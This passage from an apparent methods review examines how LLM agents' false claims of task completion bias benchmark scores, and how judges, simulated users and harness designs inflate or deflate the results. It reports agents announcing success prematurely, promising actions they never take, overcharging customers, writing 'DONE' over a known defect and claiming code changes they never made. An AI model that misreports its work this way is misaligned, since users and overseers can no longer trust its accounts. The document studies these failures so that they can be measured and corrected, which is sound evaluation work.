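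That score is a fair record of what the agent delivered, but it doesn't measure whether the agent could have done the research if somebody had answered "Go on." The same distinction applies to the maze example. The pairs achieved 30 percent when one agent's claim was enough to end the dialogue, and could have achieved 44 percent if it had not been. Both rates are accurate, and the objection is correct that 30 percent doesn't understate what the pairs achieved under that rule. But it is too low as a measure of how well two models can combine their maps and agree on a route.

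There is good reason not to blame the whole loss on the agents. The false claim is the agent's mistake, but the experimenters decided that a single unconfirmed claim would end the game. They also told the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. A different rule would produce a different score, even with the same models and the same mistakes. When outside software stops an agent, the stopping rule clearly causes the loss. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a system that ends unpromising runs to save energy, and counts potentially successful runs that the system cuts short as false positives.

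If judging completion is part of the skill under test, the solo and collaborative conditions should test it in the same way. But only the solo models had a chance to review their work before it counted. Part of the measured gap between them may therefore reflect the lack of that chance instead of any difficulty in working together.

Which rate matters more depends on how people use the models. If a shop's system closes the conversation as soon as the agent says a return is complete, the measured rate, which includes early endings, reflects what customers experience. If customers can reply that the refund hasn't arrived and the agent then continues, the uninterrupted rate is closer to what they will experience.

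The weighted outcome measures only the distance covered, so anyone who regards a premature claim as a failure to collaborate cannot rely on it to penalise that claim. In the invented maze, a pair that falsely announces success three moves from the goal scores 0.5, while a pair that makes no false claim, searches until the turn limit and ends four moves away scores 0.33. The frequency of premature claims, q, therefore needs to be reported separately.

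## How believed claims raise measured performance

If the 100 hypothetical dialogues with 30 real successes and 40 premature claims were scored by the agents' own claims, the success rate would be 70 percent, 40 points above the actual rate.

A language-model judge that reads the transcripts will probably reject some of the false claims and accept others, so its figure will usually fall between 30 and 70 percent.

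### What an imperfect judge reports

Let p be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The judge then reports

observed rate = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose an evaluator accepts 95 percent of successes and 25 percent of failures. If the true success rate p is 0.30, then out of 100 tasks it accepts on average 28.5 of the 30 successes and 17.5 of the 70 failures, so the observed success rate is 46 percent.

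The value of f depends on the agents as well as the judge. If the judge accepts a failed run only when an agent claims success in it, then

f = c·b

where c is the share of failed runs with a false claim and b is the share of those claims that the judge believes. In the example, c is 40/70, or 57 percent, so a judge with an f of 0.25 believes about 44 percent of the false claims.

The judge also rejects a few real successes, which lowers the observed rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the overestimate becomes an underestimate when the true success rate p rises above f/(f + 1 − t), which is 83 percent in the example. Success rates on hard tasks are well below such a threshold, so even a careful judge can inflate the score. Command-a solved 2 percent of its mazes when paired with a copy of itself, and a judge that accepted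 only 5 percent of failures would report about 7 percent.

Even a program that checks the route can pass a failed run if the grader's list includes moves the agents never agreed on, such as B's last move in the worked maze transcript.

The two errors in the score can also cancel out. Early endings remove 14 successes from the example if r, the share of stopped pairs that would have recovered, is 0.35. The judge's mistakes add a net 16. The observed 46 percent is therefore close to the uninterrupted rate of 44 percent, even though the judge is wrong about 19 of the 100 dialogues.

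### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

In the example, (0.46 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) returns the true 0.30. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It has four conditions:

- The judge must accept successes more often than failures, so that t is greater than f.
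- Researchers must estimate t and f from runs whose true outcome they know, and the judge must make errors at the same rates in the runs they want to score.
- The two sets of runs must be independent, an assumption that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly.
- The observed rate must lie between f and t, or the corrected rate falls below 0 or above 1. In small samples this can happen by chance.

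A scoring system that passes everything fails the first condition. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When a gate passes everything, t and f are both 1, so the correction divides by zero.

In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge flagged a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use its scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge was therefore not the main problem, and no formula can correct the resulting score because the score never included the judge's verdict.

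The correction also costs precision. Writing o for the observed rate, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of dialogues the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes used to estimate f and t. Suppose researchers establish the true outcomes of 100 further dialogues and find 70 failures and 30 successes. The corrected rate for the original 100 is then 30 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If the judge scored an unlimited number of dialogues, the margin would still be about 11 points. Reporting the success rate in the 100 checked dialogues would give a margin of 9 points, so this judge adds nothing useful.

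A newer method, PPI++, starts from the checked dialogues and uses the judge only to refine the result:

estimate = success rate in checked runs + λ·(judge's rate in scored runs − judge's rate in checked runs)

The weight λ is chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. When the judge is poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the success rate in the checked runs.

### How a confident model can overtake a better one

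Suppose a second model succeeds in 40 percent of its dialogues but seldom claims success falsely, so the judge accepts only 5 percent of its failures. With t still at 0.95, its observed rate is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 41 percent. It therefore ranks below the first model, which has an observed rate of 46 percent but a true rate of only 30 percent.

The difference in f can arise even if the judge is equally lenient towards both models. If it accepts 44 percent of false claims from each, f differs only because the first model makes such claims in 57 percent of its failures and the second in about 11 percent. A difference of this size is realistic, since the share of failures with a false claim of success varied even more between models in Advani's customer-service data.

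Correcting each model with its own f restores the true rates of 30 and 40 percent. Using the first model's f for both makes the comparison worse, because the second model's corrected rate becomes (0.41 − 0.25)/0.70, or 23 percent, and it trails by 7 points instead of 5.

Lee and colleagues point out that t and f can carry over to new data with a different mix of successes and failures. This requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an answer is right. A judge swayed by confident closing messages violates that assumption.

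*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, though with exam questions instead of dialogues. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but two language-model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

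Correcting with shared error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ did best, but it put Gemma about 14 points ahead, three times the real lead. When a judge is this poor at assessing one of the models, ranking them requires a better source of ground truth.

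### Simulated users who accept a claim or leave too soon

When a simulated user believes a false claim that the task is complete, the score rises only if the scoring relies on what that user says. If a program checks the database instead, the score usually falls because the user ends the conversation before the task is done.

Conversations that end too early are an old problem in user simulation. In *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024) used a framework that ended a conversation when the user expressed thanks, so a user who wrote "Thanks for booking my flight. I also need a hotel" didn't get the hotel. They removed the rule, but the booking system under test still forced an early end in 27 percent of the 45 dialogues that annotators checked from their own simulator, DAUS.

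More recent simulators choose when to end the conversation, and they also make mistakes. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, tested simulated customers on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ²-bench. Five existing designs ended the conversation too early in 8 to 12 percent of cases and confirmed things without grounds in 7 to 8 percent. ARGUS, which keeps an explicit list of the customer's unfinished requests, reduced these rates to 6.4 and 4.9 percent.

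With the largest Qwen3 model as the customer, switching from the standard simulator to ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 50.4 to 64.4 percent in the retail tasks but lowered it from 47.2 to 42.4 percent in the airline tasks. ARGUS changes more than how conversations end, so these differences don't measure the effect of early departures alone.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) comes closer to separating the types of error. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user. The average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. The simulated users' most common fault, volunteering information before the agent asked for it, lowered the pass rate by only 4 points on average. A rarer group of faults, which includes stopping early and accepting an inadequate result, lowered it by 52 points.

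Simulated users also make false claims. In one of Jain and Sandhu's telephone-support runs, the user said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. The run still counted as a success. Giving the simulated user a phone to check is therefore only a partial safeguard, because the user may report a step or result without using the phone.

Estimates of how often such errors matter vary widely. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of the same kind, chose GLM-5.2 as its simulated user because it made the fewest errors. With one of the agents, a language-model judge still found errors that affected the result in 23.9 percent of conversations. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two human annotators found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. They counted an error as critical only if it could stop a competent agent from succeeding. This definition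 excludes errors that make success easier, so their low count is weak evidence about inflated scores.

Comparisons with human users suggest that simulated users can artificially raise or lower agents' measured performance. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorts failed τ²-bench runs by cause. With human users, agents succeeded in 61 percent of runs, and the user caused 21 percent of the failures. With UserLM, a model built to imitate users, success fell to 22 percent, and the simulated user caused 75 percent of the failures.

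Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. When an agent made a mistake, simulated users tended to change course quietly, while people were more likely to object. The simulators also rated the agents too favourably, and the overall ratings GPT-5.1 gave were too high by 18 percent of the scale. Experiments that rely on the simulated user to judge whether the task succeeded are therefore likely to overestimate success.

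### Wrong endings in customer service and travel

The kind of user affects how a conversation ends. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 assistants on the same tasks with users of different temperaments. On 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7 percent of conversations with self-doubting customers and 72.0 percent of those with customers who asked for reasons. Deng and colleagues trace important customer-service failures to how the conversations ended. Some customers left before the assistant had carried out a required action, and requests for reasons sometimes led the assistant to escalate the case needlessly.

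In one case, 17 of the 20 assistants correctly reinstated a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although the policy required them to close the case.

Simulated users without an assigned personality were especially quick to leave when they asked for financial advice, stopping after the first reply in 60 percent of conversations, compared with 7 percent for users with a personality. An audit judged an average of 95.7 percent of the simulated users' conversations valid across five domains. But it mainly tested whether users stayed in character and kept to their facts, so a user could probably pass and still leave too soon.

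Assistants sometimes scored higher on the travel tasks by finishing too early, because the score required a recorded choice. Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and received full marks. In another conversation, GPT-6 Luna postponed the choice, as the user wanted, and received zero.

An early ending can accidentally produce a success. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated τ-bench customer who wanted to cancel a ticket that could not be cancelled under the airline's rules. The agent, Mistral-Large-3, agreed to cancel it and asked for confirmation. The customer wrote "Yes" and put the stop marker in the same message, which ended the conversation before the agent could cancel the ticket. The correct outcome was an unchanged booking, so the program scored the conversation as a success.

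In a second case, the same model quoted $1,197 to upgrade three passengers, although that was the price for one. The customer accepted and ended the conversation before the agent could change anything. Again, the database was supposed to stay unchanged, so the run passed. Cao and colleagues found few such cases. They are an exception to the rule that early endings lower a score based on the final state, because stopping the agent early can only help its score when the right action is to do nothing.

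### One model writing both sides

Some researchers simulate a conversation by having a single model write every part. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compares this "script" mode with an "agents" mode, in which each participant has its own model and private information. Models in agents mode were worse at reaching their social goals, and their conversations flowed less naturally. Training them on scripted conversations helped only a little. Results from script mode therefore overestimate how well separate agents would do.

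In the invented maze, a model writing both A and B would have both half-maps. It would not need to ask what the other agent could see, so the joint task would become the solo task with extra dialogue. The model would also write the partner's consent to every move and to the final announcement. Since there would be no second agent who could refuse, an observer could not distinguish real agreement from invented agreement.

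Two copies of one model, such as the pairs in the maze experiment, do not have this problem as long as each copy sees only its own map. Similarly, in PersonaChatBench, the assistant never sees the simulated user's private description, and the simulated user never sees the reference answers.

Separate models can still bring back some of the advantage of a script by revealing too much. In Jain and Sandhu's successful runs, the agent made about one fewer function call per conversation and asked fewer questions when users volunteered information. It got the same score while doing less to find out what the other party knew.

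### Right results reached the wrong way

Cao and colleagues also measured a different kind of overestimate. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs had at least one violation.

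| Agent | Tasks | Success rate | Success without violations | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In one airline run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's consent and then charged $209. The final booking was exactly what the task required, so this case differs from a believed premature claim, which makes an unfinished task count as finished. The success rate p is correct here, and adjusting it for t and f would not change it. It is too high only for readers who take "success" to mean that the agent treated the customer properly.

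The distinction still affects rankings. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking in retail on success alone but fell behind it once violations disqualified a run.

Some violations involve false claims about actions. In the airline tasks, mismatches between what the agent said and what it did made up 19 percent of GPT-5's violations, 15 percent of Mistral's and 2 percent of Kimi's. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never called the function.

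Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of the flags. This supports the accuracy of the violations the judge reported, but it doesn't measure how many the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its lead over the other two models is somewhat less certain.

### Which way the score errs

The table compares the measured success rate with the rate the agents would reach if no false claim could end a dialogue. It covers only errors caused by claims and endings, and it assumes that agents rarely finish without saying so. If they often did, the rates in the column for participants' claims would be lower.

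| Who may stop the dialogue | A program checks the final state | The participants' claims decide | A language model judges the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, with a completion phrase | Too low | Too high | Too low or too high, because early endings and believed claims pull in opposite directions |
| A simulated user | Usually too low, but too high if the right outcome is no change | Too high if the user accepts false claims | Too low or too high, for the same reasons |
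| Only the harness, at the goal or the turn limit | No error from claims | Too high | Too high if most runs fail, too low if nearly all succeed |
| Only the turn limit | Correct unless the agents undo finished work | Too high | Too high if most runs fail, too low if nearly all succeed |

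## Experiment designs that limit the bias

A false claim of completion biases a score when it ends the dialogue early or is counted as evidence of success. Experimenters can prevent either effect, but most remedies also change what the experiment measures.

### Letting the harness decide when the task is done

In the original maze experiment, the position existed only in the conversation. The agents could instead submit moves through a function, and a move would count only after both had submitted it. A program would then update the position and stop the dialogue only when the agents reached the goal, hit a wall or reached the turn limit. The harness would log "ACTI!" but otherwise ignore it.

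If the program ends the dialogue when the pair reaches the goal, a false claim of completion can't cut the dialogue short, and the pair can't wander off the goal after reaching it. The program also scores the pair's real position.

The function makes the task somewhat easier because both agents have to name the same direction, so agents who use different coordinate systems can no longer drift apart unnoticed. The experiment also no longer tests whether agents act correctly on reaching the goal, although the log still shows how often they announced reaching it too soon.

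Some tasks have no state that a program can read exactly, so a fallible verifier has to decide whether they are complete. In the retail tasks of *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier at the end of each run rejected 83 of 137 wrong results and 16 of 92 correct ones. In 21 percent of runs, the agent declared a wrong result complete and the verifier accepted it, compared with 57 percent if nothing had been rejected. The agents reached the correct result only slightly more often than in a minimal harness, in 40 percent of runs compared with 38 percent. If this verifier decided when a dialogue ended, it would still accept many false claims of completion, and it would keep about one in six successful pairs talking after they had finished.

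The choice of tasks for testing such a gate also matters. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) counted 60 premature commitments in 540 τ²-bench conversations without gates, and 58 of them were in the airline tasks. A gate tested only on the retail tasks would have had two cases to prevent. The gates in that study did not behave as expected.

### Requiring both agents to confirm

A smaller change is to stop the dialogue only if the partner answers "ACTI!" with "ACTI!". This gives the partner the turn that the original rule took away, and the harness doesn't need access to the position.

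The benefit of requiring partners to confirm completion claims depends on how often they object to false ones. If they confirm a fraction a of false claims, the share of dialogues that end at a first false claim falls from q to a·q. The earlier example had 100 dialogues, with 30 successes and 40 premature claims. If partners confirm 60 percent of the false claims, 24 dialogues still end early and 16 continue. If 35 percent of those 16 go on to succeed, the success rate rises from 30 to about 36 percent. A pair can still make another false claim later, and a partner may wrongly reject a true one, in which case a successful dialogue would not end when it should.

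Partners often fail to check each other's answers. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents half the information each on 32 tasks and let either agent end the dialogue with "ACTI!" and an answer. A language-model judge then looked for signs that the agent receiving the answer had recomputed it before the dialogue ended. Successful pairs did this more often than failed ones. But pairs that skipped this step had usually also failed to combine their two halves of the information, which left the receiving agent little basis for confirming the answer. Once the analysis accounted for that failure, recomputing the answer explained almost nothing more about which pairs succeeded.

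Groups of models also tend to agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found premature consensus in 1,913 failed runs. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others did or treated the agreement as evidence.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares groups of agents with groups of people. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over, and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's first answer. In a comparison of 98 groups, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. The gap remained when the discussion could not stop early. In a version of the puzzle without a memorisable answer, groups of reasoning agents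 agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers that a check based on mutual confirmation would have accepted.

Confirmation should work better if the partner can inspect the result. This would fit the low rate of false success that Advani found in telecom tasks. In the maze, the harness could require an agent that claims completion to list the whole route and the final cell, so that the partner could compare each step with its own half of the map.

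### Reports between coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, working in separate copies. The agents exchange messages as they work but can't inspect each other's changes. The harness then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features.

The messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, and four of the five models produced fewer merge conflicts. But the messages did not help pairs complete more tasks. Pairs completed an average of 17.1 percent across the models with messages and 17.6 percent without.

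False reports of completed work were one reason runs failed. In one run, an agent promised to add two settings to a piece of code and later announced that it had added both. After the merge, one of them was missing and the tests failed. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 32 percent to agents not doing what they had promised.

Khatua and colleagues prompted their agents to send a final status message before stopping. They say that this reduced incomplete handovers, but they give no figures and used the same prompt in all their reported experiments. A compulsory report also gives the partner one more statement that it can't verify. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents exchange evidence, such as the exact line of code that defines a function. *AECP* (2026) builds on this with a protocol that checks each agent's code against its recorded commitments.

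### Answering a false claim with "not finished"

If the harness has access to the position, it can answer a premature "ACTI!" with "You have not reached the goal" and let the pair continue. It records the score at the first claim and again at the end. The first score is roughly what the original rule would have measured, and the difference between the two shows how many stopped pairs could have recovered, at least when told that they had not reached the goal.

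The message helps the agents considerably because it tells them that their shared idea of the position is wrong, which they might never have discovered on their own. They could even say "ACTI!" after every move and use the harness's replies to find the goal, so researchers should report or limit the number of claims per run. In VIGIL, even feedback that revealed nothing about completion raised several models' scores.

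A rejection may help even if it contains no information. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of getting seven coding models to check their work. In three of them, when an agent tried to stop, the harness told it that an automated check had found the task "NOT complete", whether or not the work was correct. Average accuracy still rose by 2 to 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 4 to 6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs. Costs rose by about half to three quarters. Some models did worse, including Kimi-K2.7-Code, which lost 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench under one version.

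Some of the improvement after a truthful "not finished" in the maze could come from the push to try again rather than the information. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning each false claim to one of three responses: the harness passes the claim on as an ordinary message, adds a neutral "Please continue", or says that the pair has not reached the goal. Results from the first group would estimate how pairs do without help, and comparing the other groups with it would measure the effects of the push and the information.

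The harness can also give the agent facts about its work without indicating whether the work is correct. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as brackets and flanges. After each version, the harness reported the part's measurements but not whether they met the specification. It accepted "DONE" only once the agent had seen measurements of its final version.

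One comparison kept the same feedback but dropped that rule, so agents could submit new code and declare it done in the same message. Without the rule, agents delivered 14 wrong parts as finished in 156 attempts, compared with 5 under the rule. That difference could be chance (p = 0.056), but the share of completion claims that were true was clearly higher with the rule, rising from 68 to 96 percent. Success also rose from 64 to 78 percent, so the rule changed how well the agents did the task too. For two of the four models, the comparison runs were done three months after the others, which makes the result somewhat less certain.

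Giving a model measurements does not guarantee that it will report completion honestly. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V3.2 saw that a hole went only halfway through the part, remarked that it was half the required length, and still wrote "DONE". In the maze task, an equivalent design would respond to "ACTI!" by showing the pair their current cell, and accept the phrase only afterwards. The agents would still have to notice if that cell was not the goal.

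### Fixing the number of rounds

Shi and colleagues removed the completion phrase in their version of the maze, published in October 2026. Each move follows four rounds, and the choice of the speaker in the last round becomes the move. Both agents then see the list of moves so far. The prompt still tells the agents to hurry, but they can't respond by declaring success.

One study tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini on 30 mazes, with ten runs per maze. Each maze had only one correct route. The main comparison was between messages that gave only the agent's preferred move and messages that gave a probability for each of the four directions. Stating probabilities gave GPT-4.1-mini a small advantage and the other three models none.

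Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, this at least doubled each model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities. Some of the gain comes from the layout, because the route runs from the top left to the bottom right and the correct move is down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the network.

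A premature claim cannot affect these scores, but the design no longer tests whether agents stop at the right time. Unlike in the original task, the agents don't have to track their position or agree on a move, and they can't back out of a dead end because the first wrong step ends the run. Runs can therefore still end early, but only after a real mistake. The design is also slow, since even a ten-move route takes 40 messages.

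A compromise would keep the program that tracks the position but give each pair a fixed number of moves, including moves back. Pairs could then recover from a wrong turn, and the harness could still log any claim to have arrived.

### Scoring every step

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moves furthest from free conversation. Two agents cook in a simulated kitchen. Each can reach only some of the equipment, and only one knows the recipe, so they have to talk and pass ingredients across a counter. They act through fixed commands such as "pickup(apple, ingredient_dispenser)". A run ends when they complete the order or reach the time limit, so neither agent can end it by claiming success.

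The score compares each agent's actions with a reference sequence that leads to the finished dish:

TES = (1 + β²)·D / (m + β²·n)

Here, m is the number of actions in the reference and n is the number the agent took. D is the length of the longest series of the agent's actions that matches the reference in order, and β sets how heavily wasted actions count. If there are several references, the score uses the best match. Progress completeness is the average TES of the two agents. Two other measures are how often an agent's requests for help raise the TES and how often its responses to such requests do.

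Measures of partial progress can distinguish models that have the same success rate. At the third of six difficulty levels, o1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B both completed no tasks, but their progress scores were 34 and 9 out of 100. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94 percent on the easiest tasks to 4 percent on the hardest, while its progress score fell from 86 to 22.

Scoring progress does not remove the bias by itself. Suppose the reference has eight actions and β is 1. An agent that performs the first six correctly and then stops scores 12/14, or 0.86. An agent that completes all eight but also takes six unnecessary actions scores 16/22, or 0.73. If agents could end the run themselves, the one that stopped too early would score higher than the one that finished. Collab-Overcooked avoids this problem because its harness controls when the run ends.

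It also takes more preparation. The researchers wrote the reference sequences for all 30 tasks by hand, which is practical only if a task has few good solutions. A maze doesn't require this, because a program can compute the remaining distance after every move. Recording these distances would show how far a pair had got at its first premature claim and what it did afterwards.

### Prompts, checks and training

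Some measures try to prevent the false claim instead of limiting its effect. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with software projects that take many sessions, each starting without memory of the last. Anthropic found that late in a project, a new session of the agent would see that much was already there and declare the job done. In Anthropic's harness, one agent first turned the product description into a list of tasks, and another worked through them one feature at a time. With the list, a new session does not have to rely only on its impression of the code. The article is a practical report and does not include a controlled test of how much the list reduced premature claims of completion.

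A correction measured on one model may be wrong for its successor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, so the company added context resets. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's behavior in the same harness as an example of newer models making earlier assumptions outdated.

Telling an agent to check its work has had modest effects. Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to run the finished work and read the real output. The instruction raised average accuracy by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 on SWE-bench Verified when it was in the system prompt. When it was in the user's request, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.1 on the other. Asking agents to reread their changes before finishing raised accuracy by less than a point on either benchmark.

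Agents may claim completion prematurely in part because they run the wrong checks. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get published research software working, and 102 of 181 failed runs ended because the agent decided to stop. Three of the five models accounted for 32 of these 102 runs. In all 32, the agent had run a meaningful check before stopping, but it had tested the wrong thing, used too weak a test or missed a requirement.

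A separate critic did better in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a cheaper model started afresh, tested the finished work and returned its objections. Average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, while cost rose by up to 25 percent. In a maze experiment, though, a critic that could see both maps would solve the problem that the two agents are supposed to solve by talking.

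Better prompts can also help pairs. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun and colleagues added instructions to counter ungrounded claims and failures to ask the partner questions, combine the two views or recompute the answer. Together, these instructions closed a substantial part of the gap between solo and joint work. This study, the coding experiments and the work on training models to wait for missing information all measured task scores, not the rate of premature claims, so we don't yet know whether that training reduces premature claims in dialogue.

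### What to report

Researchers who keep the original stopping rule can still report enough for readers to judge the bias. The table shows an example of such a report for two invented models, each paired with a copy of itself. Model X is from the running example.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | "ACTI!" from either agent, or 50 turns | Same |
| Dialogues | 100 | 100 |
| Dialogues ended by a premature claim | 40 | 0 |
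| False claims as a share of completion claims | 40 of 70 (57%) | 0 of 38 (0%) |
| Average progress at the premature claim | 0.5 | None made |
| Success rate, all dialogues | 30% | 38% |
| Success rate without the affected dialogues | 50% | 38% |
| Bounds on the uninterrupted success rate | 30–70% | 38% |
| Success rate after continuing without feedback | 44% | 38% |

The last row requires another experiment, but researchers can fill in the others from the transcripts and the true positions. For mixed pairs, they should also record which model made each claim. They should report how the coders distinguished claims from mere mentions of the phrase.

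Dropping the affected dialogues and reporting 50 percent for model X creates a new selection error. If M is the success rate over all dialogues and q is the share that a premature claim ended, dropping those dialogues gives a rate of M/(1 − q). This equals the uninterrupted rate only if the stopped pairs would have succeeded as often as the others. For model X, half of the stopped pairs would have had to succeed if allowed to continue. In the example only 35 percent do, so 50 percent is six points too high.

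Pairs that stopped after a false claim of completion are unlikely to be typical. Some made the claim because they had lost track of the maze, and a long dialogue gives agents more opportunities to make one. Dropping these runs would then remove many of model X's hardest mazes but none of model Y's. Removing the same mazes from both models' results doesn't solve this, because the remaining mazes are still the ones on which model X avoided a false claim.

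In *The Collaboration Tax*, dropping runs that reached the turn limit left the gap between solo and joint work unchanged. This suggests that runs that went on too long don't explain the gap, but it doesn't test the effect of runs that a false claim of completion cut short. The main score should include those runs, and a second score should exclude them to show how much they affect the result.
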